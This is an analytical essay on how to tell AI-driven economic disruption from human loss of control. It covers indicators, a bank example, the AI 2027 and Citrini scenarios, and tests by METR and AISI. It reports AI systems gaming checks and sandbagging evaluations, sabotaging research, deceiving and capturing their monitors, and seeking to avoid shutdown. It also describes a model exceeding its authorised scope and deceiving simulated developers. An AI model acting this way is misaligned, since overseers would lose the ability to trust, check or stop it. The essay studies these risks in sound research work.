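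Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, which fits the worry that people will choose AI that weakens their judgement. But according to Anthropic's summary of the research, users tended to rate these conversations poorly when they appeared to have acted on the advice, so some people do notice the problem, though only afterwards. Someone may regret a love letter within days, but a country that had handed over its civil service to AI might take decades to see the result.

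The study can't show whether society as a whole is losing control. Its definition of disempowerment excludes most loss of skill by design, so someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars doesn't count as disempowered. That is reasonable for one person with a working phone, but a society's ability to take work back from AI depends on such skills. A ministry could become completely dependent on AI without any worrying conversations, and millions of people could let a chatbot write their love letters while their government stayed in charge. The study's results therefore probably do little to distinguish economic disruption from society-wide disempowerment, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

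### Four signs that disruption is becoming disempowerment

Measuring institutions directly would be more useful, but counting how much they use AI isn't enough. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of everyone using AI to write all their code, which wouldn't necessarily disempower anyone. The indicators below are meant to track whether people could still check the work, take it back or change its direction.

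| Indicator | Does anyone measure it? | Has anyone proposed a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of consequential decisions that no person can review | Apparently not across an economy. Kulveit and colleagues propose a related count of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Apparently not |
| Time and cost of returning to human operation | Some firms may test it, but there seems to be no public series | Not for dependence on AI, though financial firms in Britain set limits on disruption |
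| The state's dependence on taxing labour | Governments publish tax receipts by type | Apparently not |
| Whether policy still changes outcomes | Only through studies of particular policies | Apparently not |

Kulveit and colleagues themselves list the tipping points as an open research question.

An auditor could test whether people can review an institution's AI decisions by planting errors in a random sample and counting how many a qualified person finds without AI help. If reviewers approve everything, including the planted errors, the institution's human review is a formality.

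Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, advise governments and organisations to track the human make-up of "decisive coalitions", the groups able to settle a decision. Suppose a committee of five decides by majority. If two members are AI systems, nothing passes without at least one person's vote. Replacing one more person with an AI raises the AI share only from 40% to 60%, but the AI members can then decide everything between them.

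Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise. Economic disruption can occur whether or not an organisation keeps that expertise, but passive loss of control becomes much more likely once it is gone. The time an organisation would need to return to human operation is therefore a better indicator of loss of control than the number of people laid off.

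The share of government revenue that comes from taxes on labour is the easiest indicator to obtain and probably the weakest. Mass unemployment would reduce income tax receipts, so the share would also fall in an ordinary economic disruption. A government with another source of money doesn't necessarily stop serving its citizens, either. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, although it also continues to tax wages heavily. A fall in labour's share of revenue is a reason to look more closely at the other indicators.

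If a government orders AI-run banks to lend more to small firms and lending rises, the government can still steer them. One failed policy is weak evidence of lost control, because policies often fail for ordinary reasons. A general decline in how often policies succeed after AI systems start administering them would be much stronger evidence, since economic disruption alone would not make AI systems stop carrying out government policy. Establishing such a decline would take years of data.

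Setting thresholds is difficult because the process has no obvious beginning. For such slow, continuing harms, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) suggests borrowing from finance, where regulators and firms set a tolerance and respond when losses exceed it. Its proposed trigger is an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm.

An alarm that only compares each year with the previous one could miss gradual disempowerment. Suppose people can review 90% of important decisions, the share falls by 3 percentage points a year, and the alarm is set for a fall of 5 points in any one year. After 20 years people can review only 30%, and the alarm has never gone off. A fixed minimum share would work better, even if the exact figure was somewhat arbitrary.

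### A bank that automates its lending

Suppose a British bank receives 2,000 loan applications a day, and its 200 loan officers each decide ten. It hands the decisions to AI agents and dismisses 140 officers. The other 60 handle appeals, and four times a year they run the service for a day without AI.

The Bank of England requires firms to set impact tolerances, the points at which disruption becomes intolerable. Suppose the bank in this example decides that it can go no more than five working days without deciding urgent applications, and it receives 600 of these a day. The 60 remaining officers can decide all 600, and they can start within a day. The bank is therefore in full control of its lending, though the job losses may be a personal disaster for the 140 people affected.

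Then a rival dismisses all its loan officers. Keeping 60 officers at £60,000 each costs the first bank £3.6 million a year, or about £7 for each of its 500,000 annual applications, so it dismisses them too. Ten years later, nobody at the bank has ever assessed a loan. A director can still switch the agents off with one command, but lending would stop for the nine months it takes to hire and train new loan officers, which is nearly 40 times the bank's own limit.

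Payroll data would be misleading, because the bank cut 140 jobs while it could still take over lending from the AI and only 60 when it lost that ability. A regulator would learn more by asking the bank to run its lending without AI for a day.

Gomez and colleagues separate four things that people may need to do after an AI incident: contain it, restore control, restore the technical systems, and restore society to its earlier state. The bank can still contain an incident in seconds, but restoring control, in the sense of having people decide on loans again, now takes nine months. If the agents have been wrongly turning away sound businesses, restoring society to its earlier state may be impossible, since some of those businesses will have closed.

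This still isn't loss of control under the working definition. The bank has a clear though expensive way to reverse its choice, because it can hire loan officers from other lenders while its customers borrow elsewhere. If every bank had made the same choice, there would be no experienced officers to hire and few people to train new ones, and switching off the agents would cut off credit to the whole economy. How to reverse the choice would be far less clear, even though every agent was still following instructions.

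Even then, the directors could keep some control. If they told the agents to cut property developers' share of lending from 30% to 20%, they could check the result in the accounts. But if they told the agents to treat borrowers fairly, they couldn't check whether the agents had complied, because nobody at the bank would know how to judge whether a loan refusal was fair. They could ask another AI system to check, but they would have no independent way to tell whether its answer was right.

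A regulator could prevent this fairly cheaply by requiring every bank to keep enough trained staff to meet its own limit. All domestic banks would then pay the £7 per application, so none would be at a disadvantage to the others. Foreign lenders without such a rule could still undercut them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this problem with any safeguard that only some countries adopt.

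## Scenarios and crisis exercises

Researchers write scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how events might unfold, and run exercises in which people practise responding to an invented crisis. They use these methods because they cannot test the next five years directly, the way a regulator can test a bank by asking it to run its lending without AI for a day.

Scenarios are useful for finding indicators. If unemployment passes 10% in one scenario and barely moves in another, unemployment is worth watching, and the scenarios also suggest when to look. But a scenario can't show that a future is likely. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%, even though each step looks likely.

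More detail makes a scenario easier to check but less likely to come true. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland says he thinks it is valuable to work out specific hypotheses even if each one is unlikely.

### Losing control during a boom

Lifland, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and three others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI systems mainly to speed up AI research, so each generation helps build the next. A progress multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain improves its training methods as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 4 in March 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September.

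As research speeds up, people become less able to check it. By April 2027, they need several days to check what a model called Agent-3 does in one day. Its training rewards success at difficult tasks but rewards honesty only where someone can verify it, so Agent-3 learns to produce work that looks good. The safety team catches it fabricating data less and less often, which could mean it has become either more honest or better at lying.

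Its successor, Agent-4, has aims that nobody gave it, including gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. In September 2027 OpenBrain finds two signs of this. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment research when Agent-3 adds random noise to them, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also pick up thoughts of deception and takeover during unrelated work. But the probes sometimes give false alarms, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

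*AI 2027* then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick fixes make the warning signs go away, and the next model, Agent-5, designs much of the system that monitors it. In December 2027, GDP is soaring and politics has become friendlier, but this is probably the last month when people have any plausible chance of keeping control. Large job losses come in 2028, after OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, and the government manages them so well that people are happy to be replaced. In 2030, a successor system kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

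Someone who waited for mass unemployment before worrying about control would therefore be too late. The "slowdown" ending, in which people stay in control, splits from the other ending at a committee vote on using Agent-4. If two members had voted the other way, the majority would have been against using it. Every figure from before the vote is identical in both endings, so its likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, and no economic statistic could have predicted the result.

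### An economic crisis with obedient agents

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is written as an investment memo from June 2028. Its introduction calls it a scenario, not a prediction, but Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested it had helped cause a dip in share prices.

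The crisis begins when firms find that AI coding agents can replace software they used to buy. Software companies lose revenue, lay off staff and spend the savings on AI. Their customers are cutting staff too, and a customer that lays off 15% of its workforce cancels 15% of its software licences. Laid-off professionals then spend less, so the businesses that sell to them also cut jobs and buy more AI.

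In the memo's scenario, a recession does not reduce investment in AI as it normally would. The memo gives the example of a company that cuts its spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its AI budget quadruples while its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million.

The damage then spreads to finance. Private lenders have made large loans to software firms, life insurers hold much of that debt, and mortgage lenders have assumed that well-paid borrowers would keep their salaries. The main dated observations are:

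- **October 2026:** Job openings fall below 5.5 million, with about 1.7 unemployed people for each opening. That implies roughly 9.4 million unemployed, or about 5.5% of a US labour force of 170 million.
- **Second quarter of 2027:** The economy is in recession.
- **Third quarter of 2027:** New claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000, and software-backed loans begin to default.
- **November 2027:** Markets crash.
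- **June 2028:** Unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its peak of October 2026.

The AI agents in the memo shop, renegotiate subscriptions and avoid card fees without being asked. They do this to save their users money, so they have a great deal of operational autonomy but no goal independence. No one in the memo tries and fails to shut an agent down. Firms keep automating because they would otherwise fall behind their competitors. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same competitive pressure, so the crisis could be an early stage of passive loss of control. But humans haven't lost control by June 2028, when politicians are still arguing about whether to tax AI computing and pay displaced workers.

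*The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (Bloch, 2026) copied the memo's title, format and date, but opened with unemployment at 3.1%. Both scenarios are coherent, yet their unemployment figures for the same month differ by seven percentage points, and neither figure is evidence that the other is wrong.

Bloch and Citrini Research disagree mainly about where displaced workers go. Bloch points out that for two centuries, predictions of lasting harm from labour-saving technology have been wrong. Citrini Research replies that the new jobs always needed people to do them, whereas AI is improving at the tasks that displaced workers would move into. Employment data could help settle this by showing whether people who lose office jobs find new work at similar pay.

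The memo's macroeconomics is weaker. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trading firm accused the memo of ignoring macroeconomic fundamentals. One example is "ghost GDP", the memo's term for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. All measured output is somebody's income. If firms stop paying it as wages, it goes to shareholders or suppliers, who may spend or invest it. Total spending can still fall if they hoard the money, but the memo doesn't establish that they would.

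### Slow adoption and ordinary controls

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to develop more like electricity or the internet. They distinguish AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications, which move at different speeds. A model might improve greatly within a year, but hospitals and other institutions where mistakes are dangerous could take decades to reorganise around it.

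Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, match each stage with a kind of evidence. Benchmarks track methods. Uplift studies, which measure how much a tool helps people work, track products. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track the slower changes in how organisations operate. A jump in benchmark scores is therefore compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but a similar jump in output across the economy would be strong evidence against it.

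The essay *AI as Normal Technology* expects people to keep control by familiar means, such as auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong, and giving each system only the permissions it needs. It also expects more human jobs to involve controlling AI, as oliviahelens notes in a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*. The essay's outline, which Stephens quotes in a post of the same title, calls superintelligence incoherent as people usually conceive it and recommends resilience as the main defence against catastrophe.

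This account has few dates to check. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, justifies this by arguing that the effects of a technology emerge from how people use it, so nobody can work them out from the technology alone. Most observers didn't foresee "AI psychosis", the harm that flattering chatbots can do to some users, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections hasn't materialised. This unpredictability is a good reason to distrust the details of the other two scenarios. But a forecast that unfolds over decades is hard to prove wrong in any particular year and gives a government little help in choosing a threshold for next year.

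In a debate that dkalish describes in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Lifland conceded that Kapoor's forecast was plausible, and both agreed that human-level AI wouldn't arrive overnight. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks wouldn't prevent the events of *AI 2027*, because those events depend on adoption inside one AI company that is eager to automate. Kapoor's case therefore depends more on whether the speed of AI research itself is also limited, which he thinks it is.

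### What would look different, and when

| Observable | *AI 2027*, race ending | Citrini Research | Narayanan and Kapoor | When they diverge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | No overall rate. Junior programmers struggle in late 2026, and large job losses come in 2028 | About 5.5% in October 2026 (implied), 10.2% in June 2028 | No rate. Work changes over decades | Late, during 2027 |
| AI revenue | The leading company takes $35 billion in 2026 | No figure for AI developers, but chipmaker Nvidia keeps setting revenue records | No figure. Economic gains lag behind capabilities | Never between the first two |
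| Automation of AI research | Multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, 4 in March 2027, 50 in September 2027 | No multiplier. By June 2028 agents do research tasks lasting many weeks | No multiplier. Progress meets speed limits | Early, but mostly out of public view |
| Evidence of deception | Flattery and hidden failures at first, signs of sabotage in September 2027, then nothing conclusive | None | No dated evidence. Auditing and monitoring limit the risk | Late, and only briefly |
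| Success of shutdown | Nobody tries. It would probably work until about December 2027 | Nobody tries, and no agent resists | Fail-safes and circuit breakers work | Never, until it is too late |

Automation of AI research is the first indicator to differ between the scenarios, but a government that relied on published products would miss the change. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret in January 2027, and only a few dozen American officials know what it can do. The indicator is also much better at distinguishing *AI 2027* from normal technology than from Citrini's crisis, because highly capable agents exist in both *AI 2027* and the crisis.

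The two scenarios later diverge on unemployment and growth. In December 2027, Citrini's economy is in recession after a crash, but people are still in charge. In *AI 2027*, the economy is booming that month, and people are about to lose control permanently. Someone who judged the risk of losing control by economic damage would worry about the wrong scenario.

The evidence of deception that could help tell the three futures apart lasts only a few weeks. Mild deception, such as telling researchers what they want to hear, appears long before any danger and would be unsurprising in all three. The sabotage appears in September 2027, and the fixes hide it soon after the October vote. After that, a clean monitoring report is about equally likely whether the system is honest or has captured its monitors.

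Testing shutdown on a single copy would be just as misleading. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't resist shutdown, because OpenBrain stops copies all the time in ordinary research, but the collective and medium-sized groups of copies within it do seek to preserve themselves. Even in December 2027 people could probably switch everything off, but officials rely on Agent-5 so heavily that they don't want to. Switching off every copy for a day would be more informative, because it would show whether the company and the government could still operate.

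The table compares three stories, and each outcome could come about in many other ways. If OpenBrain had sold its best models earlier, mass unemployment might have come before loss of control. A low unemployment rate neither indicates nor rules out that people are losing control.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first part of the AI 2027 scenario with actual events. They estimated in February 2026 that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

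| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Date of the first $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenBrain's lead over other companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months between the top US companies |

The length of coding tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from a 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error.

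The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combine the predictions. If all 15 count equally, the average is 75%, but seven of them concern computing power. They therefore average by category, which is sensible because they are more uncertain about what a given amount of computing power will achieve.

They use the estimate to revise the story's dates. In the original, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, 21 months becomes about 32, and this takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

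Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the scenario's notes that it shows roughly the most likely path, and that their median dates for human-level AI were later. Even the most likely year can be unlikely. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Some measures have since picked up. According to a comment on Second Thoughts, apparently from one of the graders, revenue is even further ahead of the scenario than it was in February.

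The forecasters deserve credit for publishing grades that could embarrass them, but the grades don't test the story's central claim. Revenue, computing power and coding ability could all have grown at the same rate if every model had been perfectly obedient. The closest thing to a test is a prediction that ordinary use in 2025 would produce no incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24. The forecasters list the "MechaHitler" episode involving xAI's chatbot Grok as a possible counterexample, but can't say how much of it users provoked.

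A good grade is therefore evidence of fast AI progress, which would bring both a jobs crisis and loss of control closer, so it is almost no help in telling them apart. The error about the size of the lead may matter more, because in the story a competitor two months behind is the main reason not to pause Agent-4, and the real gap between American companies is at least as small.

### Responding before anyone knows the cause

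In the *AI 2027* scenario, the oversight committee doesn't know whether Agent-4 is misaligned, although readers do. Crisis exercises put participants in the committee's position. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, officials had to respond before they knew who or what was attacking.

Establishing that AI agents carried out an attack takes different evidence from establishing that they had escaped human control. Thousands of simultaneous intrusions at superhuman speed would suggest that AI agents were carrying them out. But a foreign military could have ordered the attack, and its agents might look identical to ones that had escaped.

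Suppose officials begin with a 70% probability that a foreign state is responsible, 20% for criminals and 10% for an escaped AI system. Investigators then prove that AI agents carried out the attack. If that evidence is equally likely whether a state or an escaped system was responsible, and half as likely if criminals were, the weights become 70, 10 and 10. The probability of an escaped system rises only from 10% to about 11% (10/90), although officials could mistake the finding for proof that a system escaped.

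Next, investigators cut every known outside connection and the agents continue. If this is five times as likely for an escaped system as for either of the others, the probability of an escape rises to about 38%. It is still more likely that a person ordered the attack, and that person may have told the agents to carry on alone. A record of the agents' instructions would be much more informative, but a hostile government is unlikely to hand one over. Even after the Hugging Face break-in, when the company responsible was available to investigators, the outside review took about a month.

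Officials can't wait until they are certain who is responsible, because the delay would give an escaped AI system time to spread. Isolating infected networks, preserving logs and moving hospitals to manual systems would make sense whoever was behind the attack. Retaliating against another country would be disastrous if the attacker was an escaped AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. It also finds no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Such a threshold would work better if it depended on something visible early, such as agents spreading faster than responders can isolate them. Officials could then use the cause to choose what to do after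 the first response.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their decisions. The exercises contained elements of a loss-of-control incident. They were meant to test an impression among members of the institute's working group that AI researchers were focused on the specifics of loss of control while policymakers often didn't know what the term meant. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that the exercises revealed a real gap in knowledge and perception about the consequences. The result is plausible, but two exercises can't show how common the gap is, and the organisers already expected to find it.

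The gap would hurt the response to a crisis because officials would have to learn what loss of control was while deciding whether it was happening. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also use the term more loosely than the working definition does, for a system that its own operator can no longer constrain. Two officials could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to declare an emergency, if one took loss of control to mean that the operator could not constrain the system and the other took it to mean that nobody could. The institute's proposed warning levels are partly meant to give officials a common language.

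Officials also need evidence that doesn't come from the AI system under suspicion. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it could alter the records that investigators would use. In 2028, Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AI systems make the same argument in Beijing. An exercise could test whether participants seek independent evidence by giving them a false report from a trusted AI system and a way to check it that takes longer than they would like.

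Exercises that begin with an attack leave out slower crises. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), Tkeshelashvili says the most dangerous scenario is losing control so gradually that nobody notices. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI systems don't openly attack people until 2030, more than two years after control is lost. Officials could rehearse that case with a mock briefing from December 2027 that contains excellent growth figures, clean safety reports and advice from an AI assistant they all like. The exercise would test whether anyone asks to switch the assistant off for a day.

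## Tests of what AI systems can do and tend to do

Crisis exercises show how people might respond to an AI system that won't stop, but researchers have to test the systems themselves to learn whether one would behave that way. Some tests measure how much useful work a system can do. Others measure skills it would need to escape human control, such as copying itself to another computer, or record whether it oversteps its instructions when it gets the chance. A high score for useful work is about equally likely whether economic disruption or loss of control is coming, so it does little to tell them apart. Overstepping is much more informative but much harder to measure well.

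### Tests of useful work

GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI published in September 2025, uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch matched or beat the expert on just under half the tasks. A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, which measures how many whole freelance projects an AI agent can complete to a standard a client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% of them. Those models are now several generations old, but the gap still matters because a firm that wants to replace a designer needs an agent that can finish projects, and skill at self-contained tasks may not be enough.

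The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a person, so METR first times people with relevant expertise. The model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is:

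P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and k = 1, its chance of completing a two-hour task is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 33%, and its chance of completing a 15-minute task is 80%. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, and its 10% horizon is nine hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also tracks the 80% horizon.

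The relevant horizon depends on the danger. An employer can't run a payroll with an agent that fails half the time, so the 80% horizon, or a stricter one, is the better guide to job losses. An agent trying to escape might need to succeed only once, so even a 10% chance of success would be alarming if nobody noticed the failures.

eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long a model can run. A model might need only 20 minutes for a task that takes a person ten hours. A long horizon is therefore evidence of ability, but little evidence of operational autonomy.

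The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR) put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, possibly less since 2024. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a later figure of four months. At the faster pace, a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress, so a government that set a threshold at an exact horizon could easily be five months early or late.

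The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

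AI agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls with task length along the kind of curve METR uses, agents in October had a 50% horizon (the task length at which they succeed half the time) of two or three hours on this work. On METR's benchmark tasks, its most conservative estimate of the horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested in June, was 11.3 hours.

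Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do, because their designers need tasks that a computer can mark. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. This is a good reason to expect fewer near-term job losses than the benchmarks suggest, but a weaker reason to expect slow change overall, since success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

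METR has since tried to include messier work. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, stating in its title that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". They added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

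Scores for useful work help separate both dangers from a future in which AI changes little. In 2025, for example, METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement with respect to both automated AI research and "rogue replication", based partly on its time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. A model that struggles with programming tasks that take a person an afternoon is unlikely to replace a department or escape its developers' control. High scores, however, can't show which of the two dangers to expect.

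### Abilities an escape would require

An AI system can't escape if it lacks the necessary skills, so a failed test of those skills can be reassuring, even though a pass proves little. Suppose leading models pass such a test in 95% of futures heading for active loss of control and 60% of futures heading only for economic disruption. The second figure is high because agents capable enough to take jobs tend to have these skills too. A pass then favors loss of control by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 (95 ÷ 60), while a fail favors economic disruption alone by a ratio of 8 (40 ÷ 5).

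But a fail is reassuring only if the model was trying to pass. If 30% of the models that could pass in the dangerous futures hid their ability, models would pass in 66.5% of those futures and fail in 33.5%. A fail would then be only about 1.2 times as probable under economic disruption as in the dangerous futures, so the test's most useful result would provide almost no evidence. Laboratory studies have already found models deliberately scoring below their ability in order to avoid restrictions, so this is a practical problem for testers.

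The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether leading models can self-replicate, meaning copy themselves to other computers and keep the copies running. The best models' success rate on these tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI saw capabilities linked to autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model showed harmful behaviour spontaneously.

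An AI system's success rate on separate tasks can differ greatly from its success rate on a process that combines them. If replication took five steps and each worked 60% of the time, all five would work only about 8% of the time. An agent that could try each step up to three times would complete all five about 72% of the time, provided that failed attempts didn't alert anyone or make the next one harder. The danger from a given score depends heavily on whether defenders notice failures.

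Uuk and colleagues compare two studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether AI models were close to being able to replicate themselves. In neither study did a system keep itself running without human help through realistic obstacles, such as the need to obtain resources and avoid detection.

An escaping system would probably also need to break into computer networks, and AI systems have abruptly become better at this. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and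 $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. There were automated defences but nobody to respond to an intrusion, some of the usual Windows protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The models were also following the testers' instructions. A criminal could give the same instructions, so the result is at least as much evidence of a risk of misuse as of a risk of escape.

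Active loss of control can happen without an escape. In *AI 2027*, the AI systems gain control while running on their developer's computers, and the ability that matters most is AI research. The best outside evidence on this ability comes from METR's review of Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the increase in pace to the use of AI.

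That estimate falls between the scenario's multipliers of 1.5 for early 2026 and 4 for March 2027, though it isn't strictly comparable with them. *AI 2027* counts improvements in training methods, while METR measured models' scores on tasks that are easy to check, which might exaggerate the real gain. Outsiders also have to take much of the estimate on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help other developers. There was plenty of other evidence, but it was poor. In informal polls, for example, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up as high as 12 times. METR treated this as very weak evidence because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

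METR's interviewees said research at Anthropic advanced mainly with AI assisting people. OpenAI describes a similar division of labour, in which agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that run its models. Research can go much faster without loss of control when people choose the direction and check the work. Speed alone is therefore not enough to show that people have lost control, although it gives them less time to notice a problem.

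### Overstepping instructions in a simulation

Tests of what AI systems tend to do come closest to separating obedient systems from disobedient ones. In September 2026, AISI reported on a simulated security exercise it gave GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the results. GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of the exercise, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Such an attack plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. Some of Astra's actions involved deceiving the simulated developers.

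No real systems were at risk in these tests, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Astra also often asked for permission, which the older models never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI changed the instructions to explicitly limit the exercise to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets. Those runs are the clearest evidence of goal independence, because nobody could mistake the instructions for permission. The rate of attacks in those runs may be far lower than 29.2%, so that figure shouldn't be quoted as the rate at which Astra defies an explicit ban.

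Nor does the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% mean that Astra is nearly five times as inclined to overstep. A model completes an attack only if it starts one and is good enough to finish:

P(completes attack) = P(starts) × P(finishes, once started)

If both models started an attack in 40% of runs, their propensities would be identical, but Sol would complete an attack in 6.3% of runs if it finished about 16% of its attempts, and Astra would do so in 29.2% if it finished 73%. However, AISI says Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities at a higher rate, which suggests that it also started attacks more often. Publishing the attempt and completion rates separately would make the comparison much clearer.

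OpenAI's own results suggest the opposite. In a test of whether models stay within an authorised target, Sol went beyond it 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both sets of results could be accurate, because a model trained to respect boundaries in situations like those its developer expects can still overstep in unfamiliar ones. If so, the 0% result shows only that the training worked in the kind of situation tested.

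Even for that kind of case, a test with no observed failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. A model that oversteps in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 test runs without overstepping. If a company then used the model for 10,000 similar jobs a day, it would overstep about 300 times a day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states in its change log that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

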